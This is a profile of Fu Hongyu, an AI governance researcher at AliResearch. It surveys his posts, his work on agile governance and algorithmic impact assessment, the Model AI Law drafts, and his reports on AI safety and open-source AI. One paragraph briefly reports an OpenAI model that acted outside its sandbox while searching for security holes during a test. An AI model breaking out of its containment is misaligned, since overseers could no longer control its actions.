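# Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇), AI governance researcher at Alibaba Research Institute

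## Who is Fu Hongyu, and what posts has he held?

Fu Hongyu (傅宏宇) researches AI governance at Alibaba Group, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. He directs two centres at the company's research institute, AliResearch (阿里研究院), one for AI governance and one for the data economy. He also heads the research group of Alibaba's science and technology ethics committee. The most recent record of these three posts is from 25 July 2026, when 蔡 (2026) listed them in *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇：摒弃“价格战”表象，开源生态与敏捷治理将重塑AI产业格局*, after a press interview in Chengdu for the newspaper National Business Daily.

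People read Fu's work largely because he works at Alibaba, which builds the Qwen family of AI models and publishes them for others to download. In July 2025 Ye Jieping, a vice-president of Alibaba Cloud, described the family as open across all its sizes and all its kinds of input and output, according to China Daily's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025). Fu therefore studies rules that bind his own employer. He can presumably see up close how a developer deals with them, but his employer also has a financial interest in how they turn out.

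Alibaba, which sells cloud computing, is fairly open about its commercial interest in open-source AI. According to Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI* (2026), its chairman, Joe Tsai, told the 2026 World Government Summit in Dubai that companies that only develop open-source models find it hard to earn anything from a product they give away. He argued that "full-stack" companies, which also own other layers of the business such as the cloud computing on which the models run, have the advantage.

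Fu's listed posts do not involve building Alibaba's models. 林 (2026) reports in *阿里巴巴首席科学家周靖人离职？阿里集团辟谣* that Alibaba reorganised that work three times in the first half of 2026. In March the company put Tongyi Lab, which develops Qwen, into a new business group directly under the chief executive, Wu Yongming. In April it turned the lab into a division, and in June it merged that division with another lab to form Token Foundry, which also reports to Wu. AliResearch is not among the units 林 names.

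### Open-source and open-weight models

Fu and his colleagues mostly use "open-source AI" loosely, for AI whose developers publish the model, and sometimes its code, tools and data, for others to use and modify. An open-weight model meets a lower standard, which is that anyone can download its weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its output. With them, users can run the model on their own machines and train it further for a special purpose. They cannot learn from the weights alone what data went into the model or how to rebuild it from scratch.

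Most of what the press calls open-source AI is open-weight. After a discussion at Alibaba's Beijing headquarters, 李 (2025) wrote in *从技术开源到文化融合* that developers usually publish only the weights and treat the training data and methods as trade secrets. At the same event, Yang Liyun, who works on open source at a Chinese standards institute, pointed out that the existing licences were written for software and that there is no agreed standard licence for models. The research report *Open-Source AI* (2025) acknowledges in its introduction that even the basic term is in dispute. Chen and Gu (2026), in *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, call Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest open-source model in the world, and describe it as open in the sense that anyone can download it.

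The distinction matters for regulation because a regulator with a model's weights can test how the model behaves but cannot check whether its developer had the right to use the training data. Developers also cannot recall copies of weights they have published.

### AliResearch and the ethics committee

AliResearch is Alibaba's in-house body for policy and economic research. In *The 4th New Economy Think Tank Summit*, Chan (2019) called it "the research arm of Alibaba". Its director at the time, Gao Hongbing, was also a vice-president of the group. By September 2025 its president was Yuan Yuan, whom 李 quoted at the Beijing event.

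Staff profiles give a rough idea of how the institute's centres divide the work. Fu's two centres cover AI governance and data rules and policies. Gu Dengchen directs a third, the Policy and Regulation Research Center. According to CISS, Tsinghua University's *Gu Dengchen*, he works on the governance of online platforms, competition between states over technology, international compliance and the risks of doing business abroad. Gu also works on AI regulation, so the division between his work and Fu's is probably not strict. Another colleague, Junfeng Dai, researches the development of the AI industry and represents ModelScope, according to CES's *Junfeng Dai*. Alibaba started ModelScope, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2022 with a committee of the China Computer Federation. The institute also has or had a Strategic Research Center, whose deputy director handled cooperation with international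 organisations. The profile that mentions it, World Economic Forum's *Aileen Wang*, is undated and may describe an older structure.

The ethics committee is separate from AliResearch. Alibaba set it up to design an ethical framework for its AI, including internal rules and accountability measures, especially on algorithms and privacy. According to *Alibaba’s CTO On Everything You Wanted To Know About AI Ethics*, an interview on Alibaba's own news site, Alizila, the committee brought together seven outside experts in technology, law and philosophy with Alibaba staff, including members of its research division and its legal and compliance teams. Cheng Li, then the chief technology officer, chaired the committee and said that it aimed to be "a gatekeeper for tech innovation". It proposed six principles for the company's AI: put people first; be inclusive and honest; be safe and reliable; protect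 privacy; be trustworthy and accountable; and be developed through open collaboration.

It is hard to judge how strictly the committee screens products. Asked for examples of ethical practice, Cheng described changes to the search algorithm that help new merchants, a service that hides shoppers' phone numbers from sellers, and research on making AI decisions explainable. He mentioned no product that the committee had stopped or sent back, and the committee's chair was also the executive in charge of the company's technology. The interview dates from the committee's launch, so it doesn't cover what the committee has done since. It also doesn't mention Fu or a research group, so it can't be used to date the start of his post there.

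### The Chinese rules

China regulates AI through rules on particular uses. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law requires companies that make automated decisions with personal data to keep those decisions transparent, and it entitles people to an explanation when a decision significantly affects their rights. *算法透明层次论* (安, 2023) found the article too general to answer some key questions. Four government bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration of China, have also issued provisions on recommendation algorithms, which choose what users of online services see. Interim measures on generative AI services, in effect since 15 August 2023, require a company to carry out a security assessment if its service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards issued a technical document on assessing the training data,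 the model and the safety measures around it. *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平* (贾) noted that the document is not compulsory, but considered it the first time a national body had specified what such an assessment should contain. China does not seem to have adopted a general AI law by December 2026, but that is unconfirmed. The draft law that Fu helped to write is a proposal by experts and has no legal force.

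### His posts, and what came before them

The fullest account of Fu's career is HKU's *Fu Hongyu*, a one-paragraph biography for an event at the University of Hong Kong in September 2025. It lists his two directorships at AliResearch and calls him "Head Researcher" of the ethics committee. 蔡 gives the committee post in Chinese as head of its research group (研究组负责人), which is almost certainly the same job translated differently. The job is narrower than the English title might suggest, since he leads the committee's research and no source calls him its chair. Fu therefore held all three Alibaba posts both in September 2025 and in July 2026. His start dates are unknown.

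Fu is also an adjunct associate professor in the school of public administration at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, according to the HKU biography, and a researcher at Tsinghua University's Center for Industrial Development and Environmental Governance. Adjunct posts are normally part-time. The Tsinghua post may be too, but this is a guess based on 贾, who wrote on algorithm assessment for the centre and was a part-time researcher there while holding a professorship in Shanghai. The latest evidence of either affiliation is from September 2025, and the interviews of July 2026 mention only his work at Alibaba.

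According to the biography, he has also led "major projects" of the National Social Science Fund, the Chinese state's fund for social science research. This is the hardest of his credentials to assess because the biography doesn't give the projects' titles, numbers or years. Gu's profile lists him as a participant in a "key project" from the same fund, but there is no way to tell whether the two men worked on the same project.

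The rest of the paragraph lists three reports, half a dozen journal articles and the draft law. At least one strand of that work was still current in 2026. On 24 April, AliResearch's account on the messaging service WeChat posted 傅 (2026), *算法影响评估的制度定位、机制模式与改革启示*, on how to review the harm an algorithm could do.

Almost nothing is public about Fu's life before these posts. The HKU biography and the two newspaper interviews of July 2026 don't include his degrees, his earlier employers or the date he joined Alibaba. He may have trained as a lawyer, since he writes about legislation and helped to draft some, but people also come to AI governance from public administration, economics and engineering, and his one documented teaching post is in a school of public administration. Gu's profile could be mistaken for Fu's. Gu directs a neighbouring centre, has a master's degree in law from Renmin University,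 spent ten years at a think tank with government ties, and worked at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

These gaps come from a limited search and may be easy to fill. Chinese journals often print the author's degree and position at the foot of an article, and Fu has published enough articles for such notes to exist. Other researchers also publish as Hongyu Fu, so anyone searching should check the employer as well as the name.

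### Public appearances

Fu has two documented appearances at public events. The evidence for the first is the September 2025 biography on the website of the University of Hong Kong's social sciences faculty, which is a good sign that the organisers expected him. The event's name, exact day and subject are undocumented, as is his role, which could have been anything from main speaker to panel member.

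The second was in Chengdu on 25 July 2026, where Fu spoke to a group of journalists during the Digital Week of APEC, the forum for economic cooperation among Pacific Rim countries. There is no record of whether he also gave a talk. Two newspapers published his remarks. 蔡 mostly paraphrases him, while 红星新闻's *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇：发挥AI文创优势，成都可形成全生命周期数字产业生态* (2026) quotes him directly more often, so it is the safer guide to his wording.

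Fu told the journalists that Asia-Pacific economies should first build up basic capacity, so that poorer ones are not left behind, and then use standard procedures to bring their safety standards and infrastructure closer together. He said they do not need a single set of rules from above. He compared governance to fastening the seat belt in a speeding car. He called China's approach "agile governance", which means revising the rules often as evidence comes in. He said that regulators mark out what companies must not do and standards bodies quickly take up the industry's best practice, and that they apply this to the services that reach users as well as to the underlying models.

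The journalists also asked about a recent incident in which an OpenAI model had searched for security holes during a test. Fu said that the model had acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and that the case exposed an imbalance between attack and defence in cybersecurity. He proposed using more AI for defence and said that Chinese open-source models had already shown promise in this. 蔡 reports no test or example to support that claim. Attackers can download an open model as easily as defenders can, and neither newspaper reports Fu responding to this objection.

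Much of the rest was about business. Fu thought Chengdu could do well in AI for culture and the creative industries, where it has unusual data, and in robotics, where it has manufacturing, computing power and electricity. He dismissed the price war among Chinese AI companies as a surface phenomenon and said that how well a company coordinates its computing infrastructure, models and applications would decide the competition in the end. Tsai had made a similar argument in Dubai a few months earlier, and both arguments favour the same kind of company.

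His case for open-source AI is slightly at odds with this. Fu told 红星新闻 that small firms can take an existing model, adapt it to a niche and grow quickly, and that this breaks big companies' closed control of technology. Many developers on ModelScope and on Hugging Face, its American counterpart, do adapt models this way. But Alibaba is itself one of the big companies, and a small firm that builds on Qwen still has to run it on someone's computers.

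## What has he written about how AI should be regulated?

Fu's 2025 biography from the University of Hong Kong lists six journal articles. Two, one on agile governance and one on impact assessment, deal with how to regulate a technology whose harms nobody can fully predict. Judging by their English titles, the other four cover "people-oriented" governance, ways of making AI transparent, the risks of generative AI and how to govern it, and transparency in data technology.

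Only the article on agile governance has a confirmed journal, year and list of authors. The biography leaves these details out, and its English titles are so loosely translated that the Chinese originals are hard to trace. Fu's recommendations on transparency and generative AI are therefore unknown, and the titles give little indication of them. "People-oriented", for example, is a stock phrase in Chinese policy writing and would suit almost any argument.

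### Agile governance

Fu wrote *Dealing with Challenges of Uncertainty* (应对不确定性挑战：算法敏捷治理的理论界定), an article on agile governance of algorithms, with Jia Kai (贾开) and Zhao Jing (赵静). It appeared in January 2023 in 图书情报知识, a Wuhan University journal. Fu is listed last of the three, so it's unclear how much of the argument is his. In the abstract, Jia, Zhao and Fu argue that neither of the two existing approaches suits algorithms. These are "inclusive self-regulation", in which the state gives companies room and they largely police themselves, and conventional supervision by a regulator. Other writers had already proposed agile governance as a third way, but the three argue that nobody had defined it clearly.

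Their definition starts from three kinds of uncertainty. The first is "collective ignorance" (共同无知), which presumably means that the company knows no better than the regulator what harm a new system will do. A natural example is one of the article's case studies, deep synthesis, the Chinese regulatory term for deepfakes and similar generated media. A regulator can't get the facts from a company that doesn't have them. The article's remedies include "collective learning", in which the regulator and the company work out the risks together.

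Another difficulty is that the goal itself may be vague. Jia and colleagues study the fairness of algorithms that predict whether an offender will commit another crime. "Make it fair" is not a usable instruction for such an algorithm, because measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose that 50 of 100 people in group A will reoffend, and 25 of 100 in group B, and that an algorithm labels 50 people in A and 25 in B as high-risk. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk will reoffend, and the algorithm catches 60% of those who will reoffend (30 people in A and 15 in B). By these two measures it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly labels 20 of the 50 people in A who will not reoffend (40%), compared with 10 of 75 in B (13%). As long as the groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect algorithm cannot equalise all three figures. Somebody has to choose which kind of fairness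 matters most, and a general rule written in advance is unlikely to have made that choice. Jia and colleagues propose peer review as one of their mechanisms, and it seems best suited to disputes like this one.

The third kind of uncertainty is "relationship dependence", which the abstract doesn't define but probably means that an algorithm's effects depend on the people around it. The matching case is responsibility for recommendation algorithms. A false rumour can spread through a video app because a user made a video with the platform's ranking in mind, the platform ranked it, and other users clicked on it. Rules on who is responsible for what will need correcting as these people change their behaviour, a process the authors call "feedback iteration".

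The more familiar argument for agile governance is that AI is developing quickly. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University closely associated with the term, said in Sinica Podcast's *Agile Governance* that few other technologies have developed so fast, and that AI affects every area of life while biotechnology affects only some. Zhu (2026), in *A point–line–plane analysis of China's agile approach to AI governance*, writes that the Chinese approach aims to balance reducing risk with encouraging innovation.

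Fast change is a good reason to revise rules often, but not to make them lenient, since a regulator could revise strict rules just as often. Leniency has to be justified by the value of innovation or by how little the regulator knows. However, frequent revision makes it harder for companies to plan and leaves courts with less settled text to apply.

### Algorithmic impact assessment

Regulators who don't know enough to write detailed rules need a way to learn more, such as an algorithmic impact assessment. Before a system goes into use, someone reviews the harm it could do and the measures against that harm, and records the findings.

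Fu's article on AI regulation is 算法影响评估的制度定位、机制模式与改革启示 (roughly "The institutional position, mechanisms and reform lessons of algorithmic impact assessment"), which AliResearch posted in April 2026. It is probably the same work that the biography lists as "There [sic] Basic Issues of AI Impact Assessment: Policies, Mechanism and Reform", in which case Fu had written it by September 2025. Its journal and any co-authors are unconfirmed. The title gives the article's three topics but not his conclusions about them.

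The nearest substitute is a policy brief that Jia, his co-author on agile governance, wrote for the Tsinghua centre where Fu is also a researcher. It covers much the same topics: the logic of assessment, the available models and the reforms China needs. The views that follow are Jia's, and Fu may disagree with any of them.

Jia argues that assessment shifts the regulator's attention from outcomes to process. Conventional regulation responds once a risk to the public appears, with little regard for how the company produced it. Assessment intervenes in the company's development work so that it changes course early. Jia gives three reasons why algorithms need this: their risks depend on the setting in which people use them, their workings are hard to explain, and their harms show up as probabilities across many people more than in any single case. A rejected job applicant, for instance, usually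 can't prove that an algorithm was at fault, although a pattern across thousands of applicants may be obvious. An assessment should therefore build knowledge about governing algorithms and make the developer act on the findings.

Jia compares three models, which differ in who takes part and who sees the result. The oldest is the environmental impact assessment, which many countries introduced in the 1960s and 1970s. It requires more work for projects with larger effects, involves the public, and compares the project with alternatives. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a scheme for public agencies that Jia places in this tradition. It begins with a review before the agency acquires a system, followed by disclosure, a period for public comment, and a period for challenging the agency on due process grounds. The agency must later renew the assessment.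 Jia reports that critics find this model cumbersome and worry that full disclosure would expose trade secrets.

European data protection law takes a more cooperative approach. A company that handles personal data checks whether it needs an assessment, identifies the risks, reports them to the regulator with possible remedies, and consults the people concerned. It doesn't have to compare alternatives, and it decides for itself whether to publish. The idea is that companies will look harder for solutions if the regulator respects their legitimate secrets. Jia raises the danger of regulatory capture, where the regulator comes to serve the companies it is meant to oversee.

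Since April 2019, Canada's federal government has required a questionnaire before an agency buys or uses an automated system that helps make administrative decisions. Its more than 80 questions cover the business process, the data, the logic of the model and the precautions taken. The answers produce a score that places the system in one of four risk levels. The government publishes the result and reviews the questions every two years. Jia doubts that any list can cover every problem, and suspects that regulators may learn less from ready-made questions and answers than from an open inquiry.

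Jia considers China's 2024 technical document on generative AI services closest to the Canadian model. The company or an outside assessor checks the service against fixed requirements, and the possible findings are "conforms", "does not conform" and "not applicable". The questions Jia lists as still open include what should follow from those findings, how to tell whether a self-assessment is any good, and how assessment should connect with the separate duty to register algorithms. These are large gaps because the document is not compulsory, and an assessment with no settled consequence mainly serves to gather information.

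### An illustration: a hiring algorithm

In this invented example, a recruitment platform wants to use an algorithm that reads applications for warehouse jobs and picks a shortlist. Its compliance staff carry out the assessment before launch and will repeat it whenever the engineers retrain the model.

A list by Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Practical solutions of algorithm impact assessment system*, helps to decide what they should examine. Wang and colleagues, most of whom work at a Chinese government research institute for telecommunications, recommend sorting algorithms by initial risk and then concentrating on the input data and features, the goals and results of the output, the safeguards, and the response to individuals' rights. For the hiring algorithm, the staff would ask:

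- whether inputs such as age, home address or gaps in employment stand in for something the employer should not consider;
- whether the model learned to predict good workers or only to copy the choices of past managers;
- whether a recruiter can overrule it, and how often recruiters actually do;
- whether a rejected applicant can get the explanation that Chinese law requires.

In a trial with 600 men and 400 women, the algorithm shortlists 150 men (25%) and 60 women (15%). The staff trace the gap to a single feature, career breaks. The algorithm rejected everyone who had taken one, which was 60 of the men and 200 of the women. The engineers remove the feature, run the trial again and record both results.

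What happens next would depend on the model. An assessment based on the environmental model would also compare the algorithm with alternatives, such as a structured review by human recruiters, and would let the public see the comparison. Under the data protection model, the regulator might see the 25% and 15% figures, but applicants probably wouldn't. The result of a questionnaire would depend largely on whether it included a question about career breaks.

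### How much is left to the company?

The problem can also disappear on paper without anyone falsifying the figures, because the company chooses whom to count. If staff decide that applicants with a career break don't meet the job's basic requirements and leave them out of the test, the shortlisting rates become 28% for men (150 of 540) and 30% for women (60 of 200).

Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, traces this weakness to the assessments' reliance on expertise and information that only a system's creators have. Selbst argues that companies will therefore always have some discretion in practice, and that the rules won't work without their willing cooperation. This is also a serious problem for agile governance, because a regulator that learns from companies' reports will learn mostly what they choose to report, and companies have the strongest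 incentive to report selectively when the harm is profitable.

Fu has no documented reply to this objection, but his published positions partly answer it. The 2023 article explicitly treats self-regulation as inadequate, and the peer review it describes would show the company's choices to other experts. Fu also told journalists in July 2026 that Chinese regulators define what companies must not do, so flexibility would apply only within those limits. Jia goes further and warns that regulators may learn nothing from self-assessment without constraints, especially where the company is ignorant too. This is partly why Jia supports requirements fixed in advance, at least as a starting point.

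These replies only partly answer Selbst. Peer review works only if the reviewers can see the underlying data and don't depend on the company for work. Prohibitions cover harms that somebody has already recognised, while the main argument for agile governance is that many harms are still unknown. Fixed questions would considerably narrow the company's discretion, but it would still write the answers. Letting the regulator rerun the test on the raw data would address the objection more fully, though it would weaken the protection of trade secrets. Whether Fu would support such a rule is important to understanding his position, because Alibaba would have to hand over the data.

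### The draft AI law

The biography also names Fu as a co-author of China's "Artificial Intelligence Law (expert suggestion draft)". This wording fits the Model AI Law. An editors' note to Yang, Zhang and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024) describes version 2.0 of the Model AI Law as an expert draft (专家建议稿) and distinguishes it from a scholars' draft (学者建议稿), which is also unofficial and has a similar name in English.

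The lists of drafters are consistent with this. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues) credits 30 people, including "FU, Hongyu". The list doesn't give employers, but together with the biography it makes it almost certain that this is him. Zhang, Yang and five others are the named drafters of the scholars' draft, *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, which circulated in March 2024. Fu is not among them. The scholars' draft sets out when developers, providers and users are liable for misuse, and lets developers train models on copyrighted material in most cases.

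In May 2023 the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it would work towards an AI law. That August a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own proposal, the Model AI Law, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. Zhou Hui led the team. DigiChina translated this first version into English as *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). Version 1.1 followed on 7 September, with more on safety and on who is responsible for what, according to Akin Gump's *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023).

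Version 2.0 came out in April 2024. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reports that the drafters came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and included government advisers on AI legislation. It is unconfirmed whether the company was Alibaba and which version Fu first worked on.

*The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024) centres on a negative list. Developers and providers would need a licence for the kinds of AI on the list, and would only have to register the rest. This is less burdensome than licensing everything, and regulators could easily adjust the law by adding or removing items without rewriting the whole text. The third version keeps a licensing system and matches it to the level of risk.

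Version 2.0 also has rules on open-source AI, which appear to include a safe harbour that reduces or removes a developer's liability if the developer releases the AI free of charge and can show adequate compliance and safety measures. The exact terms are unconfirmed. Such a rule would encourage developers to publish models they might otherwise keep closed for fear of lawsuits, but it would also shift some of the cost of accidents onto users and third parties. Alibaba, a major publisher of open models, would stand to gain, but no source connects Fu with this or any other clause.

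China's legislature, the National People's Congress, put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, but had not published an official draft when that guide appeared.

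## What do the reports he co-wrote say about safety and open-source AI?

Fu co-wrote a 2024 report on AI safety as a global public good and a 2025 report on open-source AI. Jia Kai and Zhao Jing, who also wrote with him about agile governance, worked on both. No source identifies which parts Fu wrote, so the arguments can only be attributed to each team as a whole, and he may not agree with all of them.

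### AI safety as a global public good

The first report, 人工智能安全作为全球公共产品, came out at the 2024 World AI Conference. Its title appears in English as both "AI Security as a Global Public Good" and "AI Safety as a Global Public Good", because 安全 can mean either security or safety. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) names eight of the report's authors, with Fu seventh, and indicates that there were more.

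According to their short summary, the 2024 team treated the ability to govern AI as the public good. Countries can learn from each other's policies and coordinate their rules, as they do in aviation and nuclear safety, and when one country copies a good rule, others can still use it. The team also stressed balanced development. The summary is probably fair, since Jia and Zhao co-wrote both papers.

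Other groups have used the same phrase in a more technical sense. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), calls on states to encourage AI safety institutes, prepare for emergencies, set up a framework for safety assurance and support research on independent verification.

Economists call something a public good if one party's use doesn't diminish it and nobody can easily be excluded from it. Blomquist and colleagues contrast public goods with ocean fish stocks, which are open to many countries but can run out, and satellite networks, which can serve many users but can shut some out. A stable climate meets both conditions, and a low risk of an AI disaster roughly does too.

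Markets tend to supply too little of such goods. A company that makes its AI safer pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, and a company can free-ride by waiting for others to pay.

In an invented example with only two labs, each has discovered how to block a different misuse of AI models. Publishing a discovery lowers that lab's result by 3, because of staff time and lost advantage, but raises both labs' results by 2, because a disaster at either one would damage public trust in both. The first number in each cell is lab A's result and the second is lab B's.

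| | B publishes | B keeps its discovery secret |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A keeps its discovery secret** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A gains 1 more by staying silent than by publishing. The same is true for B, so both stay silent and get 0, although each would have gained 1 if both had published.

The result depends on the numbers. If each discovery were worth 4 to the lab that made it, that lab would publish without help from the other. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to provide a public good regardless of what others do. They suggest that states might play this role in AI safety, although powerful states acting separately could still drive each other into a race.

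They also raise two problems with the framing. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so a government may keep a safety tool secret to protect its technological lead. Talk of collective responsibility can also weaken the accountability of the few developers that could do the most to reduce the risk. This second problem is relevant to a report co-written by an employee of one of those developers.

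### Cooperation as the core value of open source

In the 2025 report, *Open-Source AI*, the team applied the idea of a public good to AI models. They wrote that Chinese open-source AI was giving new momentum to the creation of "global public goods", and cited their 2024 report. But the argument for publishing safety research doesn't automatically apply to publishing models, because a model that anyone can download spreads harms as well as benefits.

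Eight people drafted the 2025 report. Fu is listed third, after Jia and Zhao. He and Peng Jingzhi represent AliResearch, and the other six work at Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua and Beihang universities. The model-sharing platform ModelScope is one of the supporting organisations.

The drafters begin with what they see as the limits of competition. Many developers have relied on the "scaling law", the observation that models improve predictably with more data and computing power. This favours whoever can spend most, and the drafters think it has left a few companies working in isolation, which they call "insular vanguardism". They make three points against this model:

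- DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, released around the end of 2024, persuaded many people that a developer with limited resources can still build a strong model.
- Progress depends on several things at once, including formal mathematical knowledge, better model architectures and a closer fit between software and hardware.
- AI benefits society only when many industries use it, and a company can't bring that about inside its own laboratory.

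These points are fairly good evidence that more than spending matters. They are a weaker argument against competition, because DeepSeek is itself a competitor and its success is also what a competitive market would be expected to produce.

The drafters propose cooperation instead, which they define through three ideas. "Relationality" means that the parties recognise how much they depend on each other and take this into account when they make decisions. "Consensus" means that they share some beliefs or interests, which cooperation should reveal. "Recursion" means that each party changes how it makes decisions once it has accepted the other two ideas.

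This starting point differs from that of open-source software, which grew out of "free software". According to R Street Institute's *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate*, the programmer Richard Stallman popularised the term and emphasised users' rights to modify and share programs. The drafters argue that cooperation was a by-product of those freedoms. They say large AI models are too expensive and complicated for most users to exercise the freedoms alone, so cooperation has to be the goal itself in AI.

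### Would rival labs reason this way?

The drafters describe recursion as a move from "Nash equilibrium" to "Kantian equilibrium". In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. In the two-lab example, this is where both labs stay silent. In a Kantian equilibrium, each party picks the action that would be best for it if everyone did the same. Each lab would then compare 1 (both publish) with 0 (neither does), and publish. The drafters link this to the Confucian maxim of not doing to others what you would not want done to yourself.

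A Kantian lab is easy to exploit. If A reasons this way and B doesn't, A loses 1 and B gains 2. Even if B knows A will publish, B does better by staying silent. The drafters don't give an example of a company that accepted such a loss on principle.

Kantian reasoning also works best when the parties are in similar positions. Suppose A is far ahead and would lose 6 by publishing. If both labs published, A would gain 4 and lose 6, so it would refuse even after asking what would happen if everyone did the same. Real AI companies differ at least this much, and the leaders have the most to lose by sharing.

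Rivals can still cooperate without reasoning like Kant, for example because they expect to meet again. Suppose each lab publishes as long as the other does, and stops for good once the other holds something back. A lab that cheats gets 2 instead of 1 in that round and nothing afterwards. If the chance of another round is always better than even, a lab gets more on average by publishing than by cheating. But this only works if the labs notice cheating, and it is hard to notice a discovery that a rival never mentioned.

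The other reason is that publishing can be profitable. If publishing also brought a lab new cloud customers worth 2, the lab would gain 1 overall even if its rival published nothing. This explanation fits Alibaba better than the Kantian one, since Alibaba's chairman has argued that companies with a cloud business are best placed to earn money from open-source AI. It would also explain why a company might publish some models and keep others closed, as Alibaba does.

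### The survey of open-source developers

The 2025 report also includes what its drafters believe was the first survey of people who take part in Chinese open-source AI. They ran it with ModelScope from 14 to 19 July 2025, advertised it on the platform's home page and in a developers' group, and received 1,136 valid responses.

When asked why they had joined an open-source AI community, 70% of respondents said they believed AI should be open. The next most common reason, at 43%, was that the community made models easier to use. Fu and his co-authors conclude that the respondents don't act purely out of self-interest. This gives some support to their theory of cooperation, but an individual developer gives up very little by believing in openness, while a company may have to give away a model that was expensive to train.

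Safety had the least support of the six possible benefits of open source that the survey asked about. The drafters put its support at 61%, compared with more than 70% for each of the other five. The 61% includes everyone who thought open source "sometimes" improves safety, and only 28% of respondents chose the strongest answer.

The survey also asked why people would choose an open or a closed model:

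| Reason | For choosing open | For choosing closed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | 56% | 29% |
| Easier to deploy | 48% | 27% |
| Better control of safety risks | 32% | 43% |
| Better model quality | 12% | 27% |

The safety figures are harder to interpret than the others because "control" could mean at least two things. A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers controls where its patients' data goes. The provider of a closed model controls what its users can do with it, and can cut off someone using it to plan a crime. So some of the 32% and some of the 43% may have been thinking of different risks.

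Asked what holds back the adoption of open-source AI, 37% of respondents chose unknown safety risks, the most common answer, while 36% said that AI wasn't open enough and 23% cited problems with legal compliance. The drafters take this to mean that uncertainty worries people more than the prospect of breaking clear rules. Twenty-six percent doubted that open models would get long-term support. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* describes a similar problem of free-riding, in which adopters enjoy lower costs while the people who maintain popular models may lack resources.

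The survey's main weakness is its sample. People who visit ModelScope and volunteer to answer questions about open source are likely to be enthusiasts, so the 70% figure can't be applied to Chinese AI developers in general. A larger sample from the same home page wouldn't fix this.

Alibaba also had an interest in the results. It publishes Qwen, helped to start ModelScope and employs two of the drafters, and a finding that developers love open models is good for its business. The doubts about safety are more credible because both the sample and the sponsor's interests would tend to make the answers more favorable to open models. But these doubts are still opinions, and a poll of developers can't establish whether open models are more dangerous.

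### The five proposals

The drafters end with an agenda for "responsible open-source AI":

1. Support research and public communication on open-source AI, and build agreement on its importance.
2. Reform its governance in line with how the technology and the industry develop.
3. Make safety part of the open-source spirit, treat AI safety as a public good, and narrow the gap between those who can manage the risks and those who can't.
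4. Bring open-source AI into more industries, and train people who understand both AI and their own field.
5. Build institutions that reward cooperation, including suitable ethics, organisations and ways to share the gains.

The drafters say explicitly that supporting open source doesn't mean letting it develop without order. But the agenda's five proposals are so general that a company could endorse them all without changing its next release. The agenda doesn't specify which models are too dangerous to publish, what tests a developer should run first, or who should pay for those tests.

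The third proposal has the most to do with safety. It recommends self-governance by the open-source community and "governing in application", which means dealing with risks as people use the models. It also mentions the changing conditions for safety when developers open up the most advanced ("frontier") models, but doesn't propose a separate rule for them.

### What happens when a released model turns out to be dangerous?

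The strongest objection to open-weight models is that nobody can recall them. Suppose someone finds an easy way to strip out a released model's safeguards and use it to write malicious software. If the model is closed and runs on the developer's servers, the developer can fix it for everyone and block the accounts involved. With public weights, the developer can release a safer version, but anyone can keep using the old one.

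Once an open-source model is released, regulators can revise the rules for the next one, but they can't recall the copies already on thousands of hard drives. This complicates the idea of governing in application and Fu's work on agile governance, since both rely on correcting mistakes as evidence comes in.

The drafters credit the Chinese open-source community with safety measures that include ethical initiatives, community rules, codes of conduct, third-party testing and checks on whether models' content complies with the law. Tests before release could prevent some harm. The other measures mostly affect people who stay on the platform and follow its rules, because a malicious user can download the model and leave.

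Alibaba's *Why Open Weight?* defends open release more directly, arguing that public access lets researchers, businesses and civil society inspect the company's models, which helps find vulnerabilities early. This argument works quite well for ordinary software, where the people running a faulty program are usually the ones at risk and so have a reason to install the fix. For AI models, inspection helps a lot against accidents but much less against deliberate misuse, because someone misusing a model has no reason to install a safer version.

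Inspection is also limited when the developer publishes only part of what went into the model. The *Alibaba Transparency Report* by Stanford CRFM, a research centre on large AI models, gave the company zero for disclosing how it acquires its training data. The Qwen 3 technical report describes the dataset as 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 119 languages and dialects. That isn't enough for an outsider to check the data for hidden problems.

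Alibaba's own practice supports the objection, since the company accepts that some models are better kept closed. It offers its most capable models only through its own tools and cloud service, partly for safety. It says this lets it monitor use in real time, enforce its rules, respond quickly to new threats and keep updating the safeguards, none of which it can do with a model running on someone else's computer. Keeping the best models closed is also a good way to make money from them, so safety may not be the main reason.

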